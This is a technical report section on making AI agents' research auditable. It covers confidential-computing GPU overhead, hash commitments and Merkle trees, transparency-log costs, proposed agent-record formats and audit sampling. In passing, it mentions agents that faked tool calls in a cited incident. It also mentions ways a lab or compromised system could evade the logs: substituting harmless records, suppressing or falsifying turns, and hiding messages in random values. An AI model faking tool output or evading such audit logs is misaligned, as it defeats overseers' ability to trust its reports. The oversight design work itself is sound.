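The accelerator computes almost as fast in CC mode as without it. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026), who work at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, timed large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI models, on NVIDIA's B300 accelerator and measured 99.8% of the normal speed. The accelerator protects its own memory by blocking outside access, which slows it little. The slowdown arises when data or commands travel between chips, where they need protection because someone with access to the server could tap or alter them.

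*Copies between the processor and the accelerator* normally go straight from one memory to the other. In CC mode the accelerator can't read the confidential virtual machine's memory, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a shared holding area, and the accelerator fetches and decrypts it. Yin and Wang found that this cut the transfer speed from 55 to 11 GB a second. A program can also normally request a copy and carry on with other work, but in CC mode it has to wait until the copy finishes.

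The processor sends operations to the accelerator over the *command channel*, and each operation sent is called a submission. Confidential-computing (CC) mode encrypts this channel, which adds a fixed delay to every submission, however small the operation.

*Links between accelerators* matter when a model is too large for one chip, because the accelerators sharing it constantly exchange partial results. NVIDIA encrypts these links in its Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) but not in its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200).

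The total delay has two parts:

added time per step ≈ submissions × fixed cost + bytes exchanged × cost per byte

A step is one pass in which the model writes a token for each conversation in its batch. With 180 submissions per step at 12 microseconds (µs) each, the first part is about 2.2 ms, whether the batch holds eight conversations or a hundred. That adds 48% to a step that normally takes 4.5 ms, but only 10% if a larger batch lengthens the step to 22 ms. The second part doesn't shrink as a share of the step, because a larger batch also produces more partial results to exchange. A lab can reduce the first part by sending fewer, larger commands and the second by splitting the model across fewer accelerators.

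### The 2026 Blackwell study

The most thorough public measurements come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each workload twice on one server with eight B200s, once in CC mode inside a confidential virtual machine and once in normal mode in an ordinary one. Both runs used the same disks, model files and accelerators, which removes most of the hardware and software differences that distort looser comparisons. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in showing that the slowdown is small.

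A single submission took 3.45 µs in normal mode and 15.7 µs in CC mode, or about 12 µs more. In a test with an artificial version of a model's step, which had about 181 submissions, CC mode made the step take 2.41 times as long when the program sent them one at a time. The step took only 1.04 times as long when the program captured all of it as one *graph*, a recorded sequence that the accelerator replays on a single command.

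The 12 µs figure is better treated as a minimum. The unoptimised step took 3.7 ms longer in CC mode, or about 20 µs per submission, although that includes the time to copy a result back. With all eight accelerators in use, Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 µs per submission.

Their results for real models vary widely:

- A stock version of SGLang, a program that serves models to users, lost 34% to 39% of its throughput on one accelerator. It normally copies each new token back to the processor while the next step is already running, and CC mode forced it to wait. The accelerator was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%.
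- After they moved the waiting to a separate thread of the program and captured the steps as graphs, a larger model on one accelerator lost less than 1% in most tests.
- A model with 229 billion parameters, split across eight accelerators, lost about 3%. Split across four, it lost 1.5% and still produced 94% as many tokens as on eight.
- Training on eight accelerators took about 10% to 13% longer, nearly all of it from encrypted traffic between them.

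The training range leaves out one of the three tested configurations. With 8-bit numbers, which normally speed up training, each step took 24% longer in CC mode.

The study does not cover start-up, attestation or traffic between machines. Most of the serving figures come from single runs, which Asad and Grunseid say can vary by about two percentage points. They repeated the tests behind the 3% and 1.5% results at least five times.

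### Why other studies give different figures

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* estimates performance in CC mode at 98% of normal, which is close to the best results above. Several other studies, including some by companies that also sell the technology, found much larger losses.

Yin and Wang measured losses of 13% to 27% on the B300 with vLLM, another widely used serving program. They attribute almost all of the loss to slow copies. In one test, 1,138 calls to copy data accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. Asad and Grunseid also tested vLLM, but attributed the loss to about 185 submissions per step at 12 µs each. The two explanations call for different fixes, since moving copies to a separate thread doesn't reduce the number of submissions. When Yin and Wang moved the copies, they recovered up to 92% of the loss under heavy load, though they couldn't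 repeat the result before they had to return the hardware. Turning off one scheduling setting recovered 57%. A lab would probably need to fix both problems, and could find out which matters more by trying one fix at a time.

In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that the slowdown from CC mode depends heavily on the load. They work at Tinfoil, which serves every model it hosts in CC mode. With unmodified vLLM on eight B300s, CC mode made each token take 118% longer when the server handled one short request at a time, and 49% longer with 32 long ones. With a program that NVIDIA had adapted for CC mode, the slowdown was as little as 1%. Training lost 18% to 32% of its throughput, well above Asad and Grunseid's range. The gap may come from the training software, since the two studies used different programs and tested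 different models.

The H100 results differ too. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented one H100 in Google's cloud and ran it with TDX, Intel's version of the confidential virtual machine. At a fixed rate of requests, they report gaps between normal and CC mode of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. Those are percentages of the CC figure, and the losses relative to normal mode are 15.0% and 17.5%. The larger model also stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests under CC mode, compared with about 40 in normal mode. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity. They did not profile the chips, so the study can't explain where the time went. They also disabled Secure Boot, a check on the software a machine starts with, so a Verifier would probably reject this exact setup.

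The most independent measurement of the H100 found a smaller effect. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich with some support from Intel, measured a loss of 4% to 8% for a model with 7 billion parameters. The loss shrank with larger batches and longer prompts. The tests used an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud and an older version of vLLM, so the setup differed from the Google test in several ways.

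*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Murcia and IBM, reports the largest gap for the H100. When three models took turns on one GPU, normal mode had 45% to 70% higher throughput, so CC mode lost 31% to 41%. Each model answered requests at about the same speed in both modes. The loss came from copying 16 to 27 GB of weights across the encrypted boundary at every swap.

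The table converts each result to the share of normal throughput lost.

| Study | Accelerator | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Large model, adapted software | 1.5–3% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | One small model | 4–8% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | vLLM, various settings | 13–27% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Fixed rate of requests | 15–17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Small model, stock SGLang | 34–39% |
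| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Models swapped in and out | 31–41% |

Much of this spread comes from how often the software crosses an encrypted boundary and how much computing it does between crossings. The accelerator generation also matters. Verma and Drean found that CC mode multiplied the time to launch an operation and wait for its result by about four on Blackwell and by 2.6 on Hopper. In CC mode, Blackwell also turns off a feature that lets the switches between accelerators add up partial results, because the switches now lie outside the protected area. A faster accelerator also finishes computing sooner, so the same fixed delay takes up a larger share of the step.

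### What agents would lose

An agent's turn in the reference deployment is short. The model reads about 1,500 new tokens, mostly tool output, and writes 500. The 1% to 3% loss in the Blackwell study applies to replies of about 2,000 tokens. For prompts of 1,024 tokens, Asad and Grunseid measured these losses as they varied the length of the reply:

| Tokens written | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| 256 | 14.4% |
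| 512 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 1.1% |

Processing a prompt makes the accelerators exchange partial results for many tokens at once, and a short reply involves little low-overhead generation to offset that. In another of their tests, with 512 tokens in and 512 out, the loss was 7.4%. For agents, 7% to 10% is therefore a safer planning figure than 1% to 3%, even with well-adapted software. A lab that uses speculative decoding, in which the server predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them, could lose more. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding roughly tripled the overhead on a single accelerator, to about 70%.

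*Long contexts* can make the loss either larger or smaller. In the Blackwell study, with prompts of 32,000 tokens and short replies, one model lost 14.5% when the accelerators split its attention layers between them. Another model lost only 1.9% without this split, but the two tests also used different numbers of accelerators.

While an agent waits for a tool to run, the server may move the conversation's stored results, its *cache*, out of the accelerator's memory. The reference deployment has 40 agents for each of its 750 accelerators. Suppose each agent has a context of 100,000 tokens and the cache takes 100 kB a token, or 10 GB per agent. The 40 caches would need 400 GB, more than the 288 GB on a B300. Each accelerator also begins about one turn a second, so it might have to copy back 10 GB every second. That takes 0.18 seconds at the normal 55 GB a second and 0.9 seconds at 11 GB a second,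 which would leave the link almost no spare time. To reduce the problem, a lab could use more accelerators or run several copying programs at once, which raised the speed to 34 GB a second in Yin and Wang's test. Yin and Wang also found that the wait for the first token after restoring a cache was 131% longer, but only 2% longer once they changed the scheduling setting.

*Tools* mostly run on ordinary processors, which also slow down in a confidential virtual machine. Chrapek and colleagues ran a document search system inside TDX and found it 6% to 7% slower. If the same applied to every tool, the 30 seconds of tool time in a 40-second turn would grow by about two seconds, or 5% of the turn. This would delay the agents but not require more accelerators. Careless settings can cause much larger slowdowns. In the same study, spreading a model across two processors raised the overhead to between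 12% and 24%, and one memory setting raised it from about 5% to 42%.

Confidential computing probably slows small experiments most. Agents write a lot of test code that they run once, and such code tends to send operations one by one instead of capturing them as a graph. Verma and Drean found that running vLLM without graph capture added 25 to 35 percentage points to its overhead. They mention that some tools for studying a model's internals have to run this way. Small models also lose more than large ones, because each operation does less computing. On a single H200, a model with 8 billion parameters lost 8% of its throughput, while one with 70 billion lost 1%. Forms of training that need less computing lose more too. On eight accelerators, training only a small set of added weights lost 30% to 32%, compared with 18% to 21% for training the whole model.

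### Training across machines

Labs train their largest models across several machines, and none of these studies tests that kind of training in CC mode. There are reasons to expect a large slowdown. Accelerators in different machines normally exchange data directly through the network card, bypassing the processors. Asad and Grunseid report that CC mode blocks this, so the data has to go through both machines' processors and the encrypted holding areas. Chrapek and colleagues cite a speed of about 3 GB a second between confidential machines, compared with 40 GB a second in normal mode. They add that encrypting the network traffic can itself reduce performance by up to 90%.

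If a training run spent 10% of each step on traffic between machines, and that traffic took 13 times as long, the whole step would take about 2.2 times as long. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then do the work of about 45,000. Real runs overlap some of this traffic with computing, which would reduce the slowdown, but a lab would still need to measure it before planning a large run in CC mode.

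Frequent small exchanges between accelerators can slow encrypted training severely. For *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues at the University of Southern California trained six models on up to eight accelerators. NVIDIA had not released drivers for this mode, so they wrote their own encryption software to imitate it. On four accelerators, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average as without encryption, and 41.6 times as long for the worst model. Each exchange of results between *n* accelerators needed 4 × (*n* − 1) rounds of encryption or decryption. The worst model made 142 exchanges per step, or 1,704 rounds on four accelerators. Combining the data into fewer, larger exchanges cut that model's slowdown to 3.03 times.

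These multiples don't describe current accelerators, because Blackwell's links have encryption built into the hardware and the losses measured on real machines are far smaller, at 10% to 32%. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the ordinary processors to become the main bottleneck beyond eight accelerators, because the data then has to pass through those processors.

Newer hardware may remove much of this slowdown. An emerging standard called TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine exchange data directly with an accelerator or network card, without going through the holding area. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Rubin is the company's third generation with CC mode, and VentureBeat reports that Rubin's 72-accelerator racks encrypt every connection. Neither source gives measurements of training across racks.

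### Profiling, start-up and compatibility

CC mode also makes performance harder to measure, a loss that throughput figures don't capture. An agent diagnosing a slow training job, as in the first example session, would normally profile it, recording how long each operation takes on the accelerator. NVIDIA deliberately disables this recording in CC mode because the timings could leak what the chip is computing. Asad and Grunseid found that a common timing function could even return negative durations. This misled a program that picks the fastest method by timing several, and they had to switch it to another clock.

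The agent could still time the whole job and profile the code running on the ordinary processor. If it needed more, the lab could repeat the job on a machine in normal mode, but the attested log wouldn't cover that part of the research. Asad and Grunseid found the source of the delay by turning on a debug mode, which they kept out of their speed tests because it slows the work.

CC mode also makes jobs slower to start. The machine must boot its protected software, produce its attestations and wait for someone to check them. Loading the model also means copying every weight across the slow boundary. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model with 120 billion parameters using the standard method, and 8.4 seconds after they rewrote the loader to copy through several secure channels at once. Opening those channels for eight copying programs took 5.2 seconds and closing them took 3.9 seconds,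 so the new loader saves the most time when it keeps them open between loads.

These delays hardly matter for a server that runs one model for a month, but they add up for experiments. If the reference deployment's agents start 720,000 jobs a day on one accelerator each, and CC mode adds a minute to each job, the delays take up 12,000 accelerator-hours a day, equivalent to 500 accelerators sitting idle all day. The minute is an assumption, since the Blackwell study did not time start-up. A lab could avoid most of the delay by keeping attested machines running and sending them new jobs, but the attestation made at start-up would not cover code that arrives later, so the logging program on the machine would have to record the hash of each job's code before the code runs.

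An accelerator can also slow down if an earlier job leaves it in a bad state. Asad and Grunseid found that this sometimes happened to a B200 after a test, and that one early run showed a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%. They rebooted between tests, which they present as advice for clean measurements, not as a rule for normal use. A lab that runs many short jobs should still check for the problem.

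Confidential computing also works only with a narrow set of hardware and software. NVIDIA's requirements for protecting eight Hopper accelerators as a group include a recent driver and firmware, one of two supported systems for running virtual machines, and particular versions of Ubuntu Linux. Older NVIDIA chips such as the A100 have no confidential-computing mode, and a lab that uses Google's or Amazon's accelerators needs an equivalent from those companies. On the B300, Yin and Wang could divide a server only into groups of one, two, four or eight accelerators.

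They also found that the attestation doesn't cover the software that controls the switches between accelerators, or the routes it sets. The operator controls this software. A tenant can check that the connections appear healthy but can't prove how the operator configured them. A Verifier would therefore need other evidence to establish which accelerators worked together.

### The cost in accelerators

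A 3% loss in a data centre of 100,000 accelerators equals the output of 3,000 of them. Baker and colleagues use a price of $2 an hour for an H100, or $17,520 a year, so 3,000 accelerators cost about $53 million a year. Newer chips rent for more, which would raise every figure in the table.

| Throughput lost | Accelerators' worth of work | Cost per year | Where a loss of this size occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
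| 1% | 1,000 | $17.5 million | Best case for serving |
| 3% | 3,000 | $53 million | Well-configured serving, long replies |
| 10% | 10,000 | $175 million | Serving with short replies, some training |
| 35% | 35,000 | $613 million | Stock serving software |

To recover the lost output, a lab has to buy more accelerators than the table shows, because CC mode slows the extra ones too. A 3% loss requires 3,093 more accelerators, and a 35% loss requires about 54,000. Adapting the serving software to cut the loss from 35% to 3% would be worth $560 million a year if the whole data centre served models.

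A lab could instead use CC mode only on the machines that run its agents. The reference deployment needs about 750 accelerators, which cost $13 million a year. Losing 3% of that capacity would cost $0.4 million a year, losing 10% would cost $1.3 million and losing 35% would cost $4.6 million. Even the smallest loss is about four times the cost of keeping two years of logs in AWS's standard storage. Hashing the logs, by comparison, takes about 1% of a single processor core.

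How much of the data centre needs confidential computing depends on what the Verifier needs to confirm. Running the agents on attested machines lets the Verifier confirm that the transcripts are what the harness recorded, but not what happened on the accelerators that ran the agents' experiments and training jobs. Covering those accelerators too means applying CC mode to most of the data centre, including stock software and training across machines, where the slowdown is largest or unknown.

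Logging would add much less overhead for a lab that already used CC mode for another reason. NVIDIA markets the mode to companies that build frontier models as a way to protect their models on other companies' infrastructure. A lab that had adopted it for that purpose would already be running at the slower speed, and would need to add only the logging program, the signing key and a Verifier to check the attestations.

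## Hash commitments: small records that depend on kept originals

Full retention of agents' transcripts preserves the most evidence, but a frontier lab is unlikely to let a rival state read them. With hash commitments, the Prover keeps the transcripts, and the Verifier can demand the text behind any hash it holds.

A commitment should be *binding*, meaning the Prover can't later pass off a different text as the original. It should also be *hiding*, meaning the Verifier can't work out the text from the commitment. A standard hash function is binding for any text, but it hides only text that is hard to guess.

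### Joining the hashes

The Prover first hashes each record, for example each turn of a session. A *Merkle tree* then lets it send the Verifier far less data than the full list of hashes. The software hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single hash, the *root*, remains. The root depends on every record, so the Verifier needs to hold only the root.

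Suppose a tree covers eight turns and the Verifier later asks for turn 3. The Prover hands over the text of turn 3 and three hashes: the hash of turn 4, the combined hash of turns 1 and 2, and the combined hash of turns 5 to 8. The Verifier hashes turn 3, combines the result with each of the three in order, and checks that the final value equals the root. The Verifier learns nothing about the content of the other seven turns, provided nobody can guess that content from the hashes.

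Those three hashes are an *inclusion proof*. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one record among a billion needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. In a plain hash chain, the Prover would have to send the hash of every later record too. For a random record among a billion, that averages 500 million hashes, or 16 GB. *Right to History* (2026) cites Crosby and Wallach's finding that a proof of about 3 kB is enough for a log of 80 million events.

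Agents produce new records continuously, so the Prover has to keep committing to them. *Agent Flight Recorder* closes a batch after a set number of events, hashes the batch's Merkle root together with the previous batch's result, and publishes only that combined value. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the remaining records. With one batch a minute for all its agents, the reference deployment would send the Verifier 17 MB a year. Each batch would hold 45,000 turns, and proving that a turn belongs to its batch would take 16 hashes.

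The Prover can still rewrite a record until it sends the root that covers that record. Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that a commitment shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not when somebody created it. Sending roots more often shortens this window and takes little storage, since one root a second adds up to only 1 GB a year.

*Agent Flight Recorder* publishes its roots on a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events with 100 events in each batch. If each turn in the reference deployment were one event, this would cost about $544,000 a year. Publishing one root a minute at the same fee per root would cost about $1,200 a year. An agreement with a named Verifier doesn't need a blockchain, because the Prover can sign each root and send it directly. Several Verifiers should compare the roots they receive, because otherwise the Prover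 could show each of them a different history. Operators of public logs call this comparison *witnessing*, and transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* lists it as a protection against "split-view" attacks.

Both sides also have to hash exactly the same bytes. Brömme warns that two systems can hash different byte strings while their operators believe they have recorded the same event. For example, if a lab moved its logs to a new database that exports the fields in a different order, every later challenge would fail even though their content had not changed. Several proposed formats therefore fix the order of the fields and how numbers are written. A lab could also keep the exact bytes it first hashed.

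### How much text goes under one hash

The amount of text under each hash largely determines how much the Verifier has to store. For their data centre of 100,000 accelerators, Cankaya and colleagues calculate the worst case, a separate 32-byte hash for every output token:

200 million tokens a second × 32 bytes × 31.5 million seconds = about 200 PB a year

Each 32-byte hash takes up eight times as much space as the 4-byte token it covers. A single hash for a session of a million tokens, or 4 MB of text, would be 1/125,000 the size of the text.

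The table applies several choices to the reference deployment, assuming that the Verifier keeps every hash and that the Prover doesn't use a tree.

| Text under one hash | Hashes per year | Text to reveal for one check |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1.5 PB | 4 bytes |
| One turn of 2,000 tokens | 0.76 TB | 8 kB |
| One session of 100 turns | 7.6 GB | 0.8 MB |
| One session of a million tokens | 1.5 GB | 4 MB |
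| All agents for one minute | 17 MB | 360 MB |

The last column shows the disadvantage of large units. To check one sentence against a hash of a whole session, the Verifier's facility needs the whole session. If the check includes recomputing the model's output, the facility has to recompute everything the hash covers. Cankaya and colleagues give the extreme case of one hash for a month of a data centre's traffic, where a check would take a month of recomputation.

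The Prover's bookkeeping also gets harder when a hashed unit ends partway through a record. In an example from the same paper, each hash covers 150 network packets and each packet carries one token. If the model writes one reply of 120 tokens and then another of 70, the first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the other 40 tokens and whatever follows. When the Verifier challenges the first hash, the Prover has to know that it needs both replies and where to cut the second, so it needs an index that links each hash to its inputs and outputs. A log of agent sessions can mostly avoid this by ending each hashed unit where a turn ends.

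A Merkle tree removes much of the trade-off between storing few hashes and revealing little text. If each turn has its own hash at the bottom of the tree, the Verifier can store one root a minute and still ask for a single turn. The Prover reveals 8 kB of text and a 512-byte proof instead of the whole minute's 360 MB of transcripts. It also doesn't have to store the tree, because a processor core that hashes 500 MB a second can rebuild one minute's tree from the transcripts in under a second.

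However, a tree doesn't reduce the work of recomputation. To recompute turn 80 of a session, the facility needs everything the model had read by then, which could be about 160,000 tokens.

### Guessing a record from its hash

Short records are easy to guess from their hashes. If the Prover hashes each token separately, a Verifier can hash all of the roughly 200,000 entries in the model's vocabulary, each in its standard JSON wrapping, and look up every hash it receives.

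Cankaya and colleagues work out how long a record must be to prevent this. They assume an attacker has a chip as fast as those that mine Bitcoin, which computes 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. There are 200,000ⁿ possible sequences of *n* tokens, so in a month the chip could try every sequence of up to 3.9 tokens. A thousand chips could reach only 4.5 tokens. But real text is more predictable, and if only the 1,000 likeliest tokens need testing at each position, one chip can reach about 7 tokens.

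They therefore suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together. The attack also fails if the wrapping contains details the Verifier doesn't know, such as the exact time of the reply. They still want protection against it because future formats might drop those details to save storage.

Length is a weaker defence for agent logs, because much of what agents read is predictable. A passing test suite may print the same 500 tokens every time, so a Verifier who can run the tests can recognise the hash of the output. Single values are even easier to guess. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a format in which a record can replace a sensitive value with its plain hash. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values, and one ordinary processor core could hash them all in about two minutes.

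A better defence is to add a random value to each record before hashing it. The Prover reveals this value only when the Verifier challenges the record. With 16 random bytes, the Bitcoin chip would need more than 10¹⁷ months to try every possibility, even for a record that contains only "yes". Storing one value for every turn in the reference deployment takes 0.38 TB a year. The Prover can avoid storing the values by computing each one from a master key and the record's number.

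*Agent Flight Recorder* derives encryption keys in a similar way, with one key for each batch and a further key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't compute the others. But anyone who obtains a batch's key, for example through a subpoena, can read the whole batch. Encryption also doesn't stop someone from guessing an event's text and checking the guess, because the design commits to a hash of the unencrypted text.

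If random values leave the data centre, a Prover who chose them freely could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues therefore have both parties contribute to the random numbers in packet headers. Each party commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two, so neither party controls the result.

The hashes can also leak information through their timing and number. Emirdag notes that the time and sequence number on each record show when and how often an agent acts, even to someone who can't read the record. A lab that sent one hash per turn would show the Verifier how active its agents were each minute. Sending one root a minute instead hides most of this, although the length of a proof still roughly shows how many records the tree holds.

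### Keeping the originals

A hash can't restore a deleted transcript. If the Prover loses the text, the Verifier knows that a record existed but not what it contained. Even with hash commitments, the Prover therefore still has to store the 190 TB a year that the reference deployment produces, keep backups, and employ staff to look after them.

An agreement also has to define what happens when the Prover can't produce a record. If it accepts disk failure as an excuse, a lab could easily hide a violation by deleting the record, but if it counts every missing record as a violation, an honest lab could face sanctions over a hardware fault. The Prover can reduce that risk by storing the text at two sites before it sends the root.

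Ordinary backups are not enough, because restoring one loses every entry added since it was made. Valsorda's *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* calls them useless for a public log, whose operator has already promised to keep those entries. If a lab restored its agent logs from a copy made a day earlier, it would lose about 65 million turns whose roots the Verifier already held.

The law requires some records to be deleted. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes replacing a deleted record with a "tombstone" that gives the reason for the deletion and keeps the original's hash, so the rest of the chain can still be checked. The Verifier can see that a record is gone but can't test whether the stated reason is true.

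When the text does match, the Verifier knows only that the Prover had those exact bytes when it committed to them. Brömme notes that a compromised system could suppress the real message and commit to a harmless substitute. He cites the Hugging Face incident, in which investigators found that agents had sometimes succeeded in faking tool calls. A fake tool output matches its hash as well as a real one does. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes a similar problem with software releases, where an attacker who takes over a developer's identity can sign a malicious entry and the log will record it like any other.

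Matching hashes also do not show that the Prover hashed every record. Emirdag's format numbers each agent's records and treats a gap as evidence of suppression, but this only detects records removed after they were numbered. Brömme notes that checking for missing events requires independent information about which events to expect. A Verifier could, for example, compare the number of logged turns with the number of model calls at the gateway.

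Emirdag's proposal also relies on an independent custodian to hold the chain. If the custodian and the operator collude, they can fabricate or suppress records, which he calls the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system.

### What public logs cost to run

Public logs have used Merkle trees at large scale for more than a decade. Under Certificate Transparency, introduced in 2013, the organisations that issue website security certificates submit each one to public logs, so that site owners can find improperly issued certificates.

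Let's Encrypt, one of the largest certificate issuers, runs several of these logs. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that its older logs cost nearly seven figures a year in cloud fees, mainly because of the relational database that held the data. Each six months of certificates took up 7 to 10 TB, and answering readers required large database servers with fast disks. Clients that tried to download a whole log still sometimes overloaded those servers.

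MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes the figure. It estimates that storing a 20 TB database on AWS costs $27,600 a year, and that the whole service should cost at most $100,000 to $200,000 a year there, or under $20,000 on dedicated hardware. MerkleMap opposes the design that Let's Encrypt chose as a replacement, so it has a reason to make the old one look affordable. Even in its AWS estimate, storage is a minority of the cost.

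The replacement stores the log as plain files called *tiles*, each with 256 entries or hashes. A tile of hashes is 8 kB and covers eight levels of the tree. To check one record in a log of a billion, a reader downloads about four tiles, or 33 kB, and computes the 960-byte proof from them. Since the files never change once full, ordinary web caches can serve them, and the log needs no database to answer requests.

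Valsorda, who designed the new system, says his organisation runs such a log for $10,000 a year, including hardware, hosting and bandwidth. In June 2026 the log took up 314 GiB after compression. He estimates that four processor cores and 2 GB of memory are enough, and that the new design cuts bandwidth by almost 80%. Let's Encrypt tested three logs of this type for a year, and *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reports that one server comfortably handled the writing for each.

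Sigstore, a project that records signatures on software releases, cut the cost of its log partly by removing features. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version uses tiles, has no search index, and no longer stores the signed statements about each release. Users keep those statements themselves, along with the proof the log returns when they upload an entry. The post gives no dollar figures.

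With one entry per turn, the reference deployment would add 24 billion entries a year. That is about six times the rate of the largest certificate log so far, which Valsorda puts at 1.93 billion entries in six months. But each entry would be only a 32-byte hash, and only one Verifier, not the whole internet, would read the log. The hardware would probably cost a lab no more than Valsorda's $10,000 a year. Staff and security would cost far more, but a lab that keeps transcripts needs those anyway.

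Agents shouldn't wait for the tree. Sigstore's log takes a few seconds to respond because it processes entries in batches, and a three-second wait in every 40-second turn would slow the agents by 7.5%. An agent can instead wait only for the logging server to store the event, which takes about 1.6 milliseconds, and the server can build the tree afterwards. The delay before it does so still needs a limit. Older certificate logs could promise to include an entry within 24 hours, and Aas says that several important logs missed the deadline. In an agent log, a 24-hour delay would give the Prover a day to rewrite its records.

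### Proposed formats for agent records

No common standard for agent records exists yet. Several people have submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and each one lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Emirdag's draft expires on 15 October 2026. The table compares three drafts with *Agent Flight Recorder*, a research prototype.

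| Format | What one record covers | Text in the record | Model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | One agent action | Stored separately | Left out |
| Emirdag | One "material action" | Hashes and optional summaries | Optional hash |
| Sharif | One step, such as a tool call or its response | Hashes only | Optional hash |
| Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* | A whole conversation | Messages and tool results | Included where available |

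Emirdag's material actions include payments, contracts, access to regulated data, and changes to outside systems that are hard to undo. This category suits a bank, but an agent at a frontier lab could spend a day inventing a better training method without taking any material action.

Sharif's format covers more of an agent's work. It also requires a record before an agent carries out an action that someone has refused or passed to a human, because a log written afterwards can't prove that the check came first. But the records can't contain raw inputs or outputs, and the operator decides whether to keep those elsewhere. An operator could therefore follow the format and have no originals to show a Verifier who challenged a hash.

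These records are also much larger than the hashes inside them. *Agent Flight Recorder* adds 512 bytes per event, or about 12 TB a year if each turn in the reference deployment is one event. Sharif's records store each hash as 64 characters and include several identifiers. Assuming 1 kB per record and two records per turn, one for the tool call and one for the response, they would take up 47 TB a year, a quarter of the volume of the transcripts.

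Investigators also need to know the order of events across agents. Emirdag gives each agent its own chain, but separate chains can't by themselves prove which of two agents acted first. *Agent Flight Recorder* links the chains when one agent requests work from another, by storing the hash of the requesting agent's event in the other agent's record.

The format that Birkholz and colleagues propose comes closest to what a Verifier of research limits needs, because it keeps the reasoning and the tool results. But if one signature covers the whole conversation, checking it requires all of the text, including anything secret. *Mandato* (2026) avoids this for individual tool calls by replacing only the sensitive values with hashes and timestamping Merkle roots over batches of records.

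A lab could combine these ideas by keeping complete session records, hashing each turn with its own random value, and sending the Verifier one Merkle root a minute. For the reference deployment, the hashes and random values would take up about 1.1 TB a year, or 0.6% of the transcripts' volume.

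## Sampling: what a small share of records can reveal

The reference deployment logs about 24 billion turns a year. A Verifier that holds the hashes can demand the text of any one of them, but nobody can check them all. Sampling means choosing at random which records to deal with, and the word covers three practices that save different things:

- *Retention sampling*: the lab keeps a random share of its records and deletes the rest, which saves storage.
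- *Review sampling*: the lab keeps everything, but people or monitoring models read only a share, which saves reading.
- *Challenge sampling*: the Verifier picks some of the records whose hashes it holds, and the Prover hands over those originals for checking. This saves recomputation and exposes less of the Prover's text.

Challenge sampling saves no storage, because the Prover can't tell which originals the Verifier will ask for.

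A reviewer who finds a suspicious session can open every session that exchanged messages with it, as long as the lab kept them. Under retention sampling, the lab won't have kept most of them.

### The detection formula

Suppose a share *p* of the records misreports what happened, and a checker draws *k* records at random. Each draw lands on an accurate record with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* draws miss the false records with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Therefore:

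probability of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues work an example with 3,200 random challenges and a Prover that misreports 0.1% of its records. The chance of missing every false record is 0.999 to the power of 3,200, or about 4%, so the Verifier catches the Prover with about 96% probability. For a given share of false records, this probability doesn't depend on the total number of records, just as a poll of a thousand voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

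In the reference deployment, 3,200 turns hold only 26 MB of text. Recomputing them would take one accelerator about nine hours if the model re-reads 100,000 tokens of context for each turn at 10,000 tokens a second. Replaying whole batches of 64 requests would take about 570 accelerator-hours, which costs about $1,100 at $2 an hour.

The number of challenges rises quickly as the false share shrinks. For 95% confidence, it is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

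| Share of turns that are false | False turns in a year | Challenges for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 240 million | 300 |
| 0.1% | 24 million | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 2.4 million | 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 24,000 | 3 million |

Even the 24,000 turns in the last row are enough for a lot of research. At 2,000 tokens each, they contain more than three times as much text as the paper-writing run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed.

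The chance of detection also depends on the period sampled. If a Prover falsified 65,000 turns in one day, that would be 0.1% of the day's log but only 0.0003% of the year's. If the Verifier spread 3,200 challenges over the whole year, its chance of hitting one of those turns would be under 1%. To catch violations that last a day, it would need 3,200 challenges every day, which would keep about 24 accelerators busy if it replayed whole batches.

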